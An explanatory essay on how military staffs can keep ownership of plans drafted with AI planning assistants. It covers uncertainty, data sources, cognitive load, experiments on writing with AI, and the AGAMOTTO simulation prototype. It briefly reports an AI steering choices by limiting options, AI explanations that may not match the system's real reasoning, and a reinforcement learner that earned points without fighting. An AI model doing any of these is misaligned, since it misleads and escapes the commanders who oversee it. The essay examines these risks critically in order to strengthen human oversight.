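# Keeping human planners in charge of AI-assisted military plans: uncertainty, data sources and cognitive load

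## How military staffs plan, and where AI comes in

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare plans and advise a commander. Armies need staffs because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision, including intelligence that changes hourly, the condition of friendly units, terrain, fuel, and new orders from higher headquarters. Staff sections divide this work, with one following the enemy, another supply and another movement, and each advises the commander on its area.

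Since late 2025 the US military has given these officers AI systems on a large scale. A planning assistant is any AI system that helps a staff draft, check, compare or revise plans. It can take over some of the reading, sorting and writing, and can propose its own plans. This has raised the question of ownership, which means whether the people responsible for a plan chose it, understand it, can change it and can answer for it.

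### From mission to order

The US Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a digest of doctrine for staff officers, describes it as an iterative way to understand a situation and a mission, develop a course of action and produce a plan or order. A course of action is a possible way of carrying out the mission, detailed enough to compare with others. The process has seven steps, illustrated below with an invented case.

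A convoy must reach a position within 12 hours. The northern route takes 6 hours but depends on a bridge. If the bridge is unusable, the convoy has to turn back and arrives after 16 hours. The southern route takes 10 hours.

*Receipt of mission* comes first. Once alerted, the staff sections gather maps, the higher headquarters' order and any existing assessments. The commander and staff judge how much time they have and whether they must shorten the process. They also consider how experienced, cohesive and rested the staff is. As a rule, the headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to the units below it, which also have to plan. If a mission starts 24 hours after the headquarters receives it, the staff has at most eight hours to plan.

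Each section also keeps a running estimate, a continuously revised account of the facts and assumptions in its field. A useful estimate draws conclusions from the raw figures. In a worked example from the U.S. Army, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel. The staff deduces that the brigade can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours, and concludes that it should request 400,000 more gallons and set a limit on its advance in case the fuel does not come. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, the Army has found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their officers present data instead of conclusions.

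In the second step, *mission analysis*, the staff works out what the mission demands. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe this as an assessment of the environment, objectives, constraints and resources. For the convoy, the staff writes down that the deadline is 12 hours and that it is assuming the bridge is usable. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors made early in the process cause more and more trouble as planning goes on.

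In *course of action development*, the next step, the staff compares the strength of the two sides, generates options, allots forces to each, refines the concept, assigns headquarters to control it, and finally prepares a sketch and a written statement. The convoy's staff would have two courses of action, north and south, each with its own vehicles, timings and chain of command.

Next, in *course of action analysis*, the officers play each option through against what the enemy might do. One way to run this small-scale wargame is the box method, which concentrates on a single critical area. The bridge is an obvious choice. When someone asks what happens if it is down, the analysis produces the figure of 16 hours.

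*Course of action comparison* sets the surviving options side by side, usually in a matrix that scores them against agreed criteria. In the example, the planning assistant now recommends the northern route and gives a 90 percent chance that the bridge is usable. If that estimate is right, the convoy has a 90 percent chance of arriving six hours early and a 10 percent chance of arriving four hours late. The southern route gets it there two hours early.

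The commander then chooses a course of action (*course of action approval*), and the staff turns it into an order and hands it to those who will carry it out (*orders production, dissemination and transition*). Later changes go out as short fragmentary orders.

In practice, staffs move back and forth between the steps as they learn more, and not all of them plan well. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced an Army handbook meant to reverse the poor planning that observers kept seeing at the Army's training centres. The staffs that succeeded there had practised the process beforehand. Headquarters that combine several services use the closely related joint planning process, which also has seven steps. According to course material from the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy, both processes include mission analysis and the development and comparison of courses of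 action.

### Intent and mission command

The order a headquarters issues should not spell out everything. Its core is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. Under U.S. Army doctrine in *Mission Command* (2019), commanders prepare this statement themselves, keep it to about a paragraph, and make it plain enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Field Marshal Slim, a British commander in the Second World War, recalled that he himself drafted only the intention in the dozens of operation orders issued in his name.

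Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. The manual's historical example is an April 1864 letter in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the opposing army and get into the enemy's interior, but did not give him a plan of campaign. The rationale is that war is too uncertain for any plan to cover everything. Enemies behave unexpectedly, units use up supplies too fast, or, in another of the manual's examples, a route becomes impassable. If a convoy reaches a broken bridge, a leader who knows why the deadline matters, and not just that the order reads "north", can decide what to do next without waiting for someone to answer the radio.

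Under this doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so the commander answers for the convoy's plan whether a person or an AI system drafted it. Mission command is also slightly at odds with tools that make detailed orders quick to write. An order that dictates every turn used to take a staff hours to write, which was a reason to leave such matters to subordinates, but an AI system can produce one in seconds.

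### Planning assistants in late 2026

Planning assistants now help with most of the seven steps, but with some more than others. Collecting data and assembling briefings are the easiest jobs to hand over, since they take many staff hours but require little judgement. The War on the Rocks essay treats intelligence synthesis and course of action development as harder to hand over because they need interpretation, though they also involve comparing material in bulk and constantly updating it, which machines do well. In every official account, the commander still approves the plan.

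A two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 2025 compared an AI system with human planners at developing courses of action. The trial also appears in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Battle Network as lethal as ever, says C3BM leader*. According to War on the Rocks, the AI system built courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable, meaning that they could work given limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were viable. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI system's advantage, because a single vendor had cleaned the spreadsheets, put the data into a common form and translated the narrative material beforehand. A staff in the field would have to do that work first. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution" that still needed experienced planners to finish it.

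Other systems of this kind are experimental, such as COA-GPT, which generates multiple courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses it as a case study. It is hard to judge from outside how mature the military's own systems are. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, attribute this to secrecy, since governments and companies publish few technical details and fewer evaluations.

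The US military's broadest AI offering is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the workforce of the Pentagon, now styled the Department of War, access to commercial chat models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would be added, and ChatGPT Mil went live at the end of August alongside a government version of Grok. Lopez's official account, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning and logistics. Much operational planning is classified and therefore falls outside that scope. The site is still heavily used. In September, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported that figure from the Pentagon's top AI official. The figure covers the whole workforce,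 so it doesn't show how many officers use the site to plan operations.

Agent Network, launched in June 2026, uses software agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon is developing it with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, building on work by the companies Palantir and Lumbra. The department's project list on AI.mil describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Officials say Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets. They also promise rigorous testing, but the launch announcement contains no results. The office in charge has since been renamed the Super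 Intelligence Office, but its programmes continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In recent federal documents, "super intelligence" often just means AI.

Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's own project and much more than a planning assistant. It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data, and staffs run planning and AI applications on that data. In *Army Modernization* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit agency, divides the project into four layers: applications, data, computing infrastructure, and the radios and satellite links that move information. The immediate promise for staffs is that they will have less information to sift through. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, quoted a senior Army official on lowering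 the "cognitive burden" that digital tools impose.

Two divisions spent about ten months on prototypes. In July 2026 the Army declared the system ready for wider use, beginning with the headquarters of I Corps. But the general whose division had tested it called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Officials told reporters that some parts might not be expanded further, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that it had neither a detailed schedule nor a full cost estimate for doing so.

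Units also build their own tools. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain who leads a task force on generative AI described how his team built an agent in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Tools made this way may fit a unit's work closely, but they also add to the number of systems that someone should check.

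Nearly all the official descriptions present speed as the main attraction of AI. They state clearly that humans will make the decisions, but are much less clear about what information those humans will have when they decide.

### Where the three requirements come from

In December 2025, the month GenAI.mil opened, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) of the US Army War College wrote in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that models "must facilitate human ownership of plans and processes". To do so, they wrote, models should allow for uncertainty, make their data sources clear, and manage cognitive load (the demand that a task makes on a person's attention and working memory) to get the best from both human and machine.

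A. Blair Wilcox is a lieutenant colonel who teaches concepts and doctrine at the college and helps run its group on the future of land power. C. Anthony Pfaff directs its Strategic Studies Institute and has written for years on the ethics of military technology. Their article appeared as a "special commentary" in *Parameters*, the college's journal. Under the journal's disclaimer, such pieces are unofficial opinion, so no office has to follow them. Their experience was limited and came largely from a wargame in May 2025, in which a commercial system called Donovan failed at some essential planning tasks. The wargame took place before Agent Network or ChatGPT Mil existed.

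The three requirements also take up a single sentence in an article mostly about procurement, in which Wilcox and Pfaff argue that the Army should find out what it needs by testing AI in wargames at its own schools. The article's abstract, which Gemini wrote through GenAI.mil and one of the authors lightly edited, mentions cognitive load but not uncertainty or data sources.

Wilcox and Pfaff do not define ownership or any of the three requirements, and they propose no way to measure them. In the convoy example, a vendor could therefore argue that saying "90 percent" already accepts uncertainty, that linking to some report on the bridge already discloses a source, and that a one-line recommendation to go north keeps mental load to a minimum. A staff officer who thought these claims missed the point would find nothing in the article to prove the vendor wrong.

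## What it takes for people to own a plan

People use "ownership" to mean at least four things: authority to approve a plan or send it back, understanding what the plan does and why it should work, having helped make it, and answerability. Answerability means having to justify the plan afterwards and take the consequences if it goes wrong.

An officer can easily have authority over a plan and be answerable for it without having helped make it or understanding it. Suppose the officer in charge of a convoy comes on shift ten minutes before the order is due. The planning assistant shows a northern route and a figure of 90 percent, and she approves it. Her approval is valid, and if the convoy arrives four hours late, her superiors will ask her why. But she had no part in making the plan and doesn't know where the 90 percent came from, so she can only tell them that the system recommended the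 route.

This situation is partly an old one. Commanders have always signed plans that other people drafted, and Slim himself wrote only the intention in his orders. In a healthy staff, several people share ownership of a plan. The commander approves it and answers for it, the staff sections produce most of it, and everyone understands at least their own part. If the commander could not follow some detail, he could usually ask the officer who had worked it out. When a planning assistant has done the work, there may be no such officer to ask.

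Regulations can give a named person authority over a plan and make that person answerable for it without ensuring that they understand it. An official promise that a human will approve every plan therefore provides less assurance than it seems to.

### Four tests

An observer can check for ownership by switching the tool off and asking the staff to do four things.

To own a plan, people need to be able to explain it. For the convoy, "north is faster" leaves out the risk of missing the 12-hour deadline. The northern route takes 7 hours on average (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 16), against 10 for the southern route. But if the estimates hold, the northern route misses the deadline one time in ten, while the southern route always meets it. The recommendation to go north therefore makes sense only if arriving early is worth some risk of arriving late. An officer who can explain this understands the plan far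 better than one who can only repeat the confidence figure, and she may well decide to go south.

A staff that owns a plan should be able to name its assumptions. The obvious one is that the bridge is usable. A less obvious one is that a convoy that turns back at the bridge can still get through by another road. A staff that understands an assumption should also know what report would show that it had failed.

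To own a plan, the staff must be able to reject the assistant's recommendation, which takes time and an alternative plan as well as a "reject" button. An observer can test this by inserting a flawed recommendation into an exercise and seeing whether anyone stops it. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece, argues that a system can steer people without their noticing if it controls how many choices they see and how varied those choices are. If the assistant offered only three departure times for the northern route, for example, the officer could reject two of them and still be taking that route.

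One test of ownership is whether the staff can repair the plan. An hour after the convoy leaves, an observer announces that the bridge is down. The test should measure how long the staff takes to produce a new plan and whether that plan still serves the commander's purpose.

A staff could in principle pass all four tests without having drafted any of the plan. That seems right, since helping to make a plan is valuable mainly because of the understanding people gain from it. It is harder to say whether they can gain that understanding with less work, for instance by reading a good briefing.

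### Owning the problem

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe ownership as an attitude. They write that good staff officers "own" the problem, treating it as though the outcome would affect them personally. Officers do this for the commander, whose decision depends on their recommendations, and for the soldiers whose lives depend on the staff's work. A person will have to brief the plan and own the consequences, so planners should use AI to increase their own understanding.

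Planners should therefore think about a problem before they put it to the AI system. Whenever the system starts to weaken their understanding of the plan or the mission, they should work without it until they have regained that understanding.

The stopping rule relies on people to notice that they are losing track of the plan, and they may not. In one of the War College's wargames, a player kept deferring to the machine after the team had found the flaw in its plan. Tests by an outside observer would help. Wilcox and Metcalf also give a small example of ownership in practice. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to refine their article and, according to a note attached to it, reviewed and edited the text and take full responsibility for it.

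Wilcox and Pfaff put more weight on taking part. They quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and infer that if the act of planning is valuable to humans, taking them out of key elements of it will reduce the benefit. (Their source for the wording is a blog's list of quotations. In a 1957 speech Eisenhower put it as "plans are worthless, but planning is everything".)

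The remark may hold because a staff that has argued over two routes remembers the one it rejected, and why, even though the order mentions only the one it chose. That memory is useful if a bridge on the chosen route fails. Wilcox and Pfaff do not say which elements of planning are the key ones. Arguing about whether early arrival is worth the risk is probably one of them, but adding up march times by hand may teach an officer very little.

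In a theory published in 2001, the organisational researchers Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks proposed that people come to feel something is theirs in three ways: by controlling it, by coming to know it intimately, and by putting their own time, effort or ideas into it. They called this feeling psychological ownership. A person can feel this way about a project or an idea without having any legal claim to it.

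An officer who plans a convoy's route by hand decides where it goes, learns every bridge on the way, and spends an afternoon on the plan. An assistant that delivers a finished plan removes most of that control, knowledge and effort. The theory suggests that a designer could restore some of the feeling of ownership through any of the three, for example by letting the officer set the criteria before the system generates options.

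However, people can feel that a plan is theirs without passing the four tests. They may not understand it, for example. Officers who have worked hard on the northern route may also feel so much psychological ownership that they defend it after they should have dropped it. The feeling is useful to a commander to the extent that it makes people check, learn and repair.

### Experiments with AI-assisted writing

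The experiments on ownership of AI-assisted work mostly concern writing. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies. In the first, 30 people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York in four ways. They wrote one themselves, edited an AI draft by changing up to 30 words, chose one of three AI drafts, and were simply given an AI draft. The drafts came from GPT-3, an early large language model. For each postcard, participants marked who the text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI".

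All three methods that used AI moved ownership strongly towards the AI, and they did not differ reliably. Choosing among three drafts gave people no more sense of control than receiving a single draft. Editing did give them a greater sense of control, and people who felt more in control tended to feel more ownership. With 30 participants, the study could have missed modest differences. Still, the result about choosing is a concern for military planning, because many people imagine that the commander will stay in charge by picking one of three machine-made courses of action.

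The participants then published their postcards online with an author's name of their choice. For each AI-assisted method, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI, although most thought the text belonged to the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect. The convoy officer is in a similar position, signing for something that does not feel like their own.

In the second study, 96 people received a finished postcard and picked the author from a list that included AI, and 71 of them credited the AI. When the experimenters attributed the text to a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 credited Sasha. The share of people crediting the AI was roughly a fifth in the first study and roughly three-quarters in the second. The list may explain most of that increase, although the studies also differed in other ways. If so, adding a field for the AI system's contribution to the order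 form would be an easy way to get officers to record it.

Later work has looked at how to restore the feeling of ownership. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) found that the longer the instructions people gave the system, the more they felt that the resulting stories were theirs. The follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), also reviews earlier experiments in which writers felt more ownership when they worked the AI's suggestions into the text by hand, and less when the suggestions were whole paragraphs instead of sentences. These findings fit the idea that people feel they own what they put effort into.

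The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. The ChatGPT group reported the least ownership of their essays, and the group without tools reported the most. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting accurately from what they had just written. The quoting result is more interesting for planning because it measures knowledge. An officer who cannot recall what a plan says will struggle to explain it with the tool switched off.

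*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), a larger and more recent experiment, found that people felt less ownership of texts they wrote with even modest AI help. Its 176 participants wrote an email without help, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach". The system offered one sentence at a time, only when asked, and writers could ignore it. Compared with the email, their sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower on a 7-point scale for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Their sense of workload fell by about 0.9 points, and the quality of the texts stayed broadly similar. Because each kind of help went with a different writing task, some of these differences may come from the tasks themselves.

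Half of the participants got suggestions that imitated their own writing style, which the experimenters had sampled beforehand. This raised ownership by about 0.43 points and led people to include more of the AI's text, by about five percentage points. So the writers felt more ownership while writing less of the text themselves. A planning assistant that drafted orders in the commander's voice might have the same effect, and a vendor who measured ownership with a questionnaire could then report an improvement even though nobody understood the plan any better.

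Military staff will probably also feel less ownership of a plan when they contribute less to it, and sign it anyway, but the sizes of these effects probably won't carry over from the experiments. Most of the writers in them worked alone, on texts that nobody would act on, whereas officers work in groups, are used to signing other people's drafts, and may have to live with the result. A postcard is also finished once someone has written it, while much of the value of having planned appears only when the plan runs into trouble. None of these experiments gave people a broken version of what they had signed and asked them to fix it, which is what an experiment with a staff should do.

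### Good advice that nobody can explain

The main objection is that insisting on understanding a plan could lose a war. Hill and Blair (2025) argue this in *Alien Oracles*. Andrew Hill holds a chair of management at the Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command. Their example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when Ulysses Grant left his supply lines and marched between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried out his part, and the city fell.

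They expect AI systems to put commanders in Sherman's position. They argue that advanced AI will find strategies that people miss, because it can search enormous numbers of possibilities and learn by playing against itself, and that the more original a strategy is, the harder it will be for people to follow. In the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, experts at first thought the program's 37th move in one game was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. They add that asking for an explanation will not help much, because the system may give a reassuring one that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a commander in the middle of a battle has no time to check.

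Commanders would then have to choose between acting on advice they do not understand and risking defeat by an enemy who does act on such advice. Hill and Blair propose basing trust on cross-checks instead of explanations. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem and their answers would be compared, as artillery crews compare separately calculated firing data before they shoot. If the answers agree, the commander can act; otherwise, people step in to find out why they differ.

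This contradicts much official opinion. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) reports that numerous bodies have argued that AI-enabled weapon systems should not incorporate unexplainable AI. But that argument is about safety, so it does not answer the objection, which is about what wins and needs a reply that addresses winning.

One reply is that the machines are not good enough. Wilcox and Metcalf cite Hill and Blair and answer that the language models in their own experiments could not calculate reliably, reason about terrain or remember earlier events. This is weak as a general reply because the system they tested ran GPT-4o in mid-2025, models have improved greatly since, and Wilcox and Metcalf expect the technology to evolve.

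A better reply to Hill and Blair is that their Vicksburg example doesn't quite support their argument. Sherman understood the plan well enough to say what it was, what it assumed and how he thought it would fail, but he disagreed with it. Grant, who had the authority, had made the plan himself and could change it on the march. Somebody therefore owned the plan in all four senses. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, adds that Grant's decision may have been a gamble under political pressure more than an insight. He accepts that Grant saw possibilities that others missed, but points out that neither general had any independent way to judge the odds beforehand. Bold plans that failed are also used less often as examples.

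It is also hard to learn from an oracle's record whether to trust it. A program can play millions of games of Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a commander will see a given kind of campaign only once. Pfaff (2026) notes in *From Reliability to Fit*, a shorter companion piece, that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) make a similar point in *Integrators at War* about AI advice on whether to go to war at all: nobody can replay the decision to see what would have happened otherwise. Hill and Blair say that the military has always based trust on results. For plans of this kind, the results may be too few and too ambiguous to justify trust.

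Cross-checks help only if the systems are independent. Suppose three of them each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong about the bridge. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same outdated report, it could be one time in ten, and the commander would learn almost nothing from their agreement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which similar AI systems share the same blind spots, in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*.

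The cross-check also works against the plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep. If only one system finds a brilliant and unorthodox plan, the systems disagree, and the plan goes back for judgment to the people who supposedly cannot understand it.

Planners can understand a plan without understanding the system that proposed it, which weakens what remains of the objection. Pfaff argues that commanders and staffs do not need total explainability. They already use many tools whose inner workings they don't understand, and they trust them because someone has calibrated them, procedures limit their use, and colleagues check the results. None of the four tests requires knowing how the model works internally. A staff could examine an AI system's version of the Vicksburg plan, work out that the army would have to live off the land, and decide what would make it turn back, without knowing how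 the system produced the plan.

Pfaff warns that an opaque AI system differs from an opaque radio because it also affects what the staff pays attention to and finds plausible.

The plan then contains a step whose purpose nobody can state. Mission command gives a strong practical reason, apart from any moral one, to be wary of such a plan. The commander could not write an honest statement of intent for it, and subordinates who met a broken bridge could not tell which changes would ruin it. A commander might still reasonably accept an unexplained step that takes few resources to try and is easy to reverse, such as sending a scout down an unlikely road. Hill and Blair have shown that the choice could be painful when a step risks the whole force, but they have not shown that agreement between machines is enough to justify taking it.

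### What a commander should have known

Even a staff that does everything right will sometimes approve a bad plan, and someone will have to answer for it. In Pfaff's account, the current standard holds commanders responsible for what they *should* have known. He has argued since 2020 that AI creates a problem for this standard. If the military keeps it, commanders may avoid systems they cannot fully understand, including good ones. If the military loosens it so that commanders answer only for what they *can* know, people may use the machine's opacity to excuse human failure.

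In the convoy case, suppose the 90 percent came from a week-old report and the bridge has since collapsed. If the assistant displayed the report's date, the officer should have seen it, and either standard would hold her responsible. The case is harder if the assistant did not show the date. Under the strict standard, she is to blame for missing something she could not see in the tool, and her colleagues will conclude that it is safer not to use it. Under the loose standard, she is excused, and so is the next officer. Nobody then has much reason to demand a tool that shows dates, because signing a plan is safer when the tool shows less.

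Pfaff does not resolve the dilemma, and he makes it worse by asking whether AI changes what counts as the best possible judgement. If a planning assistant would have caught an error, a commander who chose to work without one might have to answer for that too.

Judging the choice of tool separately from the choice of route partly solves this problem. The officer could not have known the date of the report, but whoever decided that staffs would plan with a system that hides dates could have known better. Müller and colleagues observe that after a failure people usually blame either the designers or the users, and overlook the "integrators" who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They are writing about decisions to go to war, but convoy planning also has integrators, in this case whoever connected the assistant to the bridge reports and decided what the screen would show.

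Any such division of blame needs a record. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to train officers to write down the reasoning behind command decisions so that others can audit it, to organise challenges to that reasoning, to keep logs of decisions, and to maintain a way of working without AI. These proposals have no trial results so far, and they would take time that staffs are short of.

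The record would have to be made before the outcome. If the 90 percent estimate was sound, the northern route still fails one time in ten, so the convoy's arrival time does not prove whether the officer chose well. A reviewer would need to see what she knew when she approved the plan, and whether she had noticed that the southern route would have met the deadline anyway.

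## The uncertainty that no system can remove from a plan

Some uncertainty remains in even the most careful plan, so a convoy can arrive late even when its officer chose the route well. Wilcox and Pfaff want models to support ownership partly by "accepting uncertainty", which could mean at least three things.

Accepting uncertainty may mean that the assistant can work with incomplete or conflicting inputs without forcing them into one answer. Suppose yesterday's report said the bridge was open, and this morning a driver reports trucks turning back somewhere on the northern road. The assistant would keep both reports instead of blending them into a new percentage. The second report may leave the staff less sure. Pfaff notes that relevant new information can widen the range of reasonable estimates, an effect known as dilation.

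The phrase may also mean that the assistant makes the limits of its output clear, for instance by showing that the 90 percent does not account for anything the enemy might do. Or it may mean that the assistant leaves unresolved choices to people, such as whether arriving early is worth some risk of arriving late.

If a chatbot ends every answer with a warning that it may be wrong, an officer who reads the warning knows that the system has limits but still doesn't know what to doubt, which depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

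### Missing knowledge, chance and the enemy

The bridge is either usable or not, so the 90 percent describes what the staff knows about it. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of military uses of AI that learns by trial and error, lists three reasons such knowledge may be lacking: nobody has the information, someone has planted false information, or accurate information arrives late.

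The remedy is to inspect the bridge. Suppose a drone can do this in an hour while the convoy waits. If the bridge is usable, the convoy goes north and arrives after 7 hours. If not, it goes south and arrives after 11. The average is 7.4 hours (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 11), and the convoy meets its 12-hour deadline either way. Going north without inspecting the bridge averages 7 hours, so the inspection adds 24 minutes on average and removes the risk of being late. An assistant that displays only "north, 90 percent" doesn't show the officer this option. It would be more helpful if it showed that the figure is based on an old report and that a drone could check the bridge.

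Chance is different because more information does not remove it. Maintenance records might show that 2 percent of trucks break down on a journey like this one. A convoy of 30 trucks then has about a 45 percent chance of losing at least one, and the staff can't tell from the records which it will be. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who has flipped a coin thousands of times and knows the odds very well, but still can't predict the next flip. A staff deals with chance by carrying spares and leaving slack in the timetable.

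The enemy's moves are even harder to predict, because the enemy reacts to the plan. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where an enemy will move to guessing an opponent's next throw in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose the only risk is a single party of enemy soldiers, which can block either the bridge or the southern road. If the staff always takes the route with the better odds, an enemy who knows this will block that route every time. If the staff picks a route at random, the convoy gets through half the time whatever the enemy does. More data about past convoys cannot improve those odds against an enemy who also picks at random. The drone may even do harm, since circling the bridge could show the enemy which route the staff has in mind.

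Physical systems are easier to predict. Weather follows known laws and forecasters measure it at many points, yet Probasco and colleagues point out that forecasts are reliable only for about a week. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for human interactions. A single figure such as 90 percent may mix all three kinds of uncertainty. The officer needs to separate them because she can send a drone to find out about the bridge but not about the enemy's next decision.

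### Why a good record says little about a plan

Engineers usually justify trust in an AI system by its reliability. They check that it works as designed, try it in varied conditions, record its successes and failures, and ask experts whether the tests were sound. Pfaff argued in August 2026 that this approach works for some military systems but not for planning.

It works for a system that identifies vehicles. When the system labels a shape as a tank, a person can check the imagery to see whether it is one. Engineers can then count the errors and retrain the model. A high score can still mislead. Pfaff retells the story of an image classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the background. Researchers could discover this error because they could check the classifier's answers.

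Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer that more data and computing power can help to find, whereas a mystery, such as what an enemy intends, may never have an answer that anyone can confirm. Planning consists largely of mysteries. Before an operation, planners have nothing to check a plan against. Afterwards, as with Hill and Blair's oracles, the results are too few and depend too much on luck to show reliably whether the plan was good.

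This is convincing for campaigns and less so for routine work. Suppose one assistant's plans succeed 70 percent of the time and another's 60 percent. By the usual statistical standards, an army would need the results of about 350 plans from each to tell reliably which is better. A large logistics force might run that many supply convoys in a year, but no army fights that many campaigns. Much of any plan also consists of smaller claims that people can check, such as march times, fuel consumption and the state of bridges. A track record can therefore support trust in parts of a plan, and in whole plans of a kind that armies carry out often, but it gives little reason to trust the judgement that makes a campaign plan unusual.

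Pfaff proposes judging the hypotheses behind a plan instead of relying on a track record. In his example, enemy vehicles are unusually far apart, and they may be trying to avoid detection, staging a feint, or protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. The staff lists the rival explanations, including that nothing special is going on, and scores each one's plausibility by how much of the evidence it explains, ignores or contradicts. A hypothesis is coherent if it is consistent with itself and with what the staff already knows about the enemy and the wider situation. It is useful for action if it reduces uncertainty enough to justify doing something, given the risk the commander will accept.

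These standards only partly solve the original problem, because a hypothesis can be plausible, coherent and false, as a competent deception is designed to be. Language models are good at writing plausible and coherent text, so a system could score well on both standards without assessing the enemy any more accurately. To find out whether high-scoring hypotheses lead to better plans, someone would still have to keep a track record comparing them with results. Pfaff nearly concedes this when he writes that a commander can settle the matter only after acting, by seeing whether the action achieved its goal, and when he counts good decisions as evidence that the system suits its environment.

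Pfaff's best answer is for staffs to rescore their hypotheses in every planning cycle and watch how the scores change, so that they notice when their picture of the situation has begun to drift from reality. His shorter article compares this to hunting, where predators survive without catching all the prey they chase. But a predator hunts many times and a failed hunt usually does it little harm, while a headquarters that loses most of its force on the first hypothesis has no second cycle in which to correct the mistake.

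Pfaff's proposal works better as a way of deciding what to check next. If the bridge is down, vehicles should be turning back on the northern road, and a drone can look for them. This check can disprove the hypothesis within an hour, before the convoy leaves, whereas planners can only test the plan itself once the convoy is on the road.

### What simulation adds

A simulation lets a staff run a plan many times before anyone moves. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, built as part of the Next Generation Command and Control effort. The prototype connects a combat simulator to the map software that many units already use. It can play back a plan that a leader has drawn on the map, and it can search for a better one.

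Corbett tested both on a digital copy of a mock village at the Army's desert training centre in California, where a friendly squad of about ten soldiers attacked an enemy squad of the same size. The simulation left out vehicles, artillery, aircraft and weather. Playback worked, and the simulated squad followed the route, which could help a leader estimate how long the move will take and at what range the shooting will start. But the simulated soldiers could not scout ahead, take cover in buildings or call for artillery, any of which a real squad might do.

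The search for better plans failed. It used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives points for good results and gradually favours the actions that scored well. Corbett ran it on a high-end desktop computer with a limit of six hours, about the time a small unit has to plan. In the first setup, the score levelled off after nearly four hours, but the squad never destroyed the enemy. Corbett then tried four variations, and the squad killed nobody in the highest-scoring one, which averaged 8.66 points per run.

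Corbett thinks the software settled too early on a mediocre solution. The scoring rules may explain why. The software earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, or 9.5 points for wiping out all ten. It also earned 0.002 points each time it moved closer to the enemy, which could add up to 10 points over a run of 5,000 steps. A squad that crept towards the enemy and never fought could therefore score as well as one that won. Gallitelli cites a human version of this error, the "body count" by which Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured progress in Vietnam.

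The next idea, which Corbett hasn't tested yet, is to start the search from the leader's own plan and let the software improve it. This would fit well with the leader's ownership of the plan, since the leader would have to make one before seeing the machine's.

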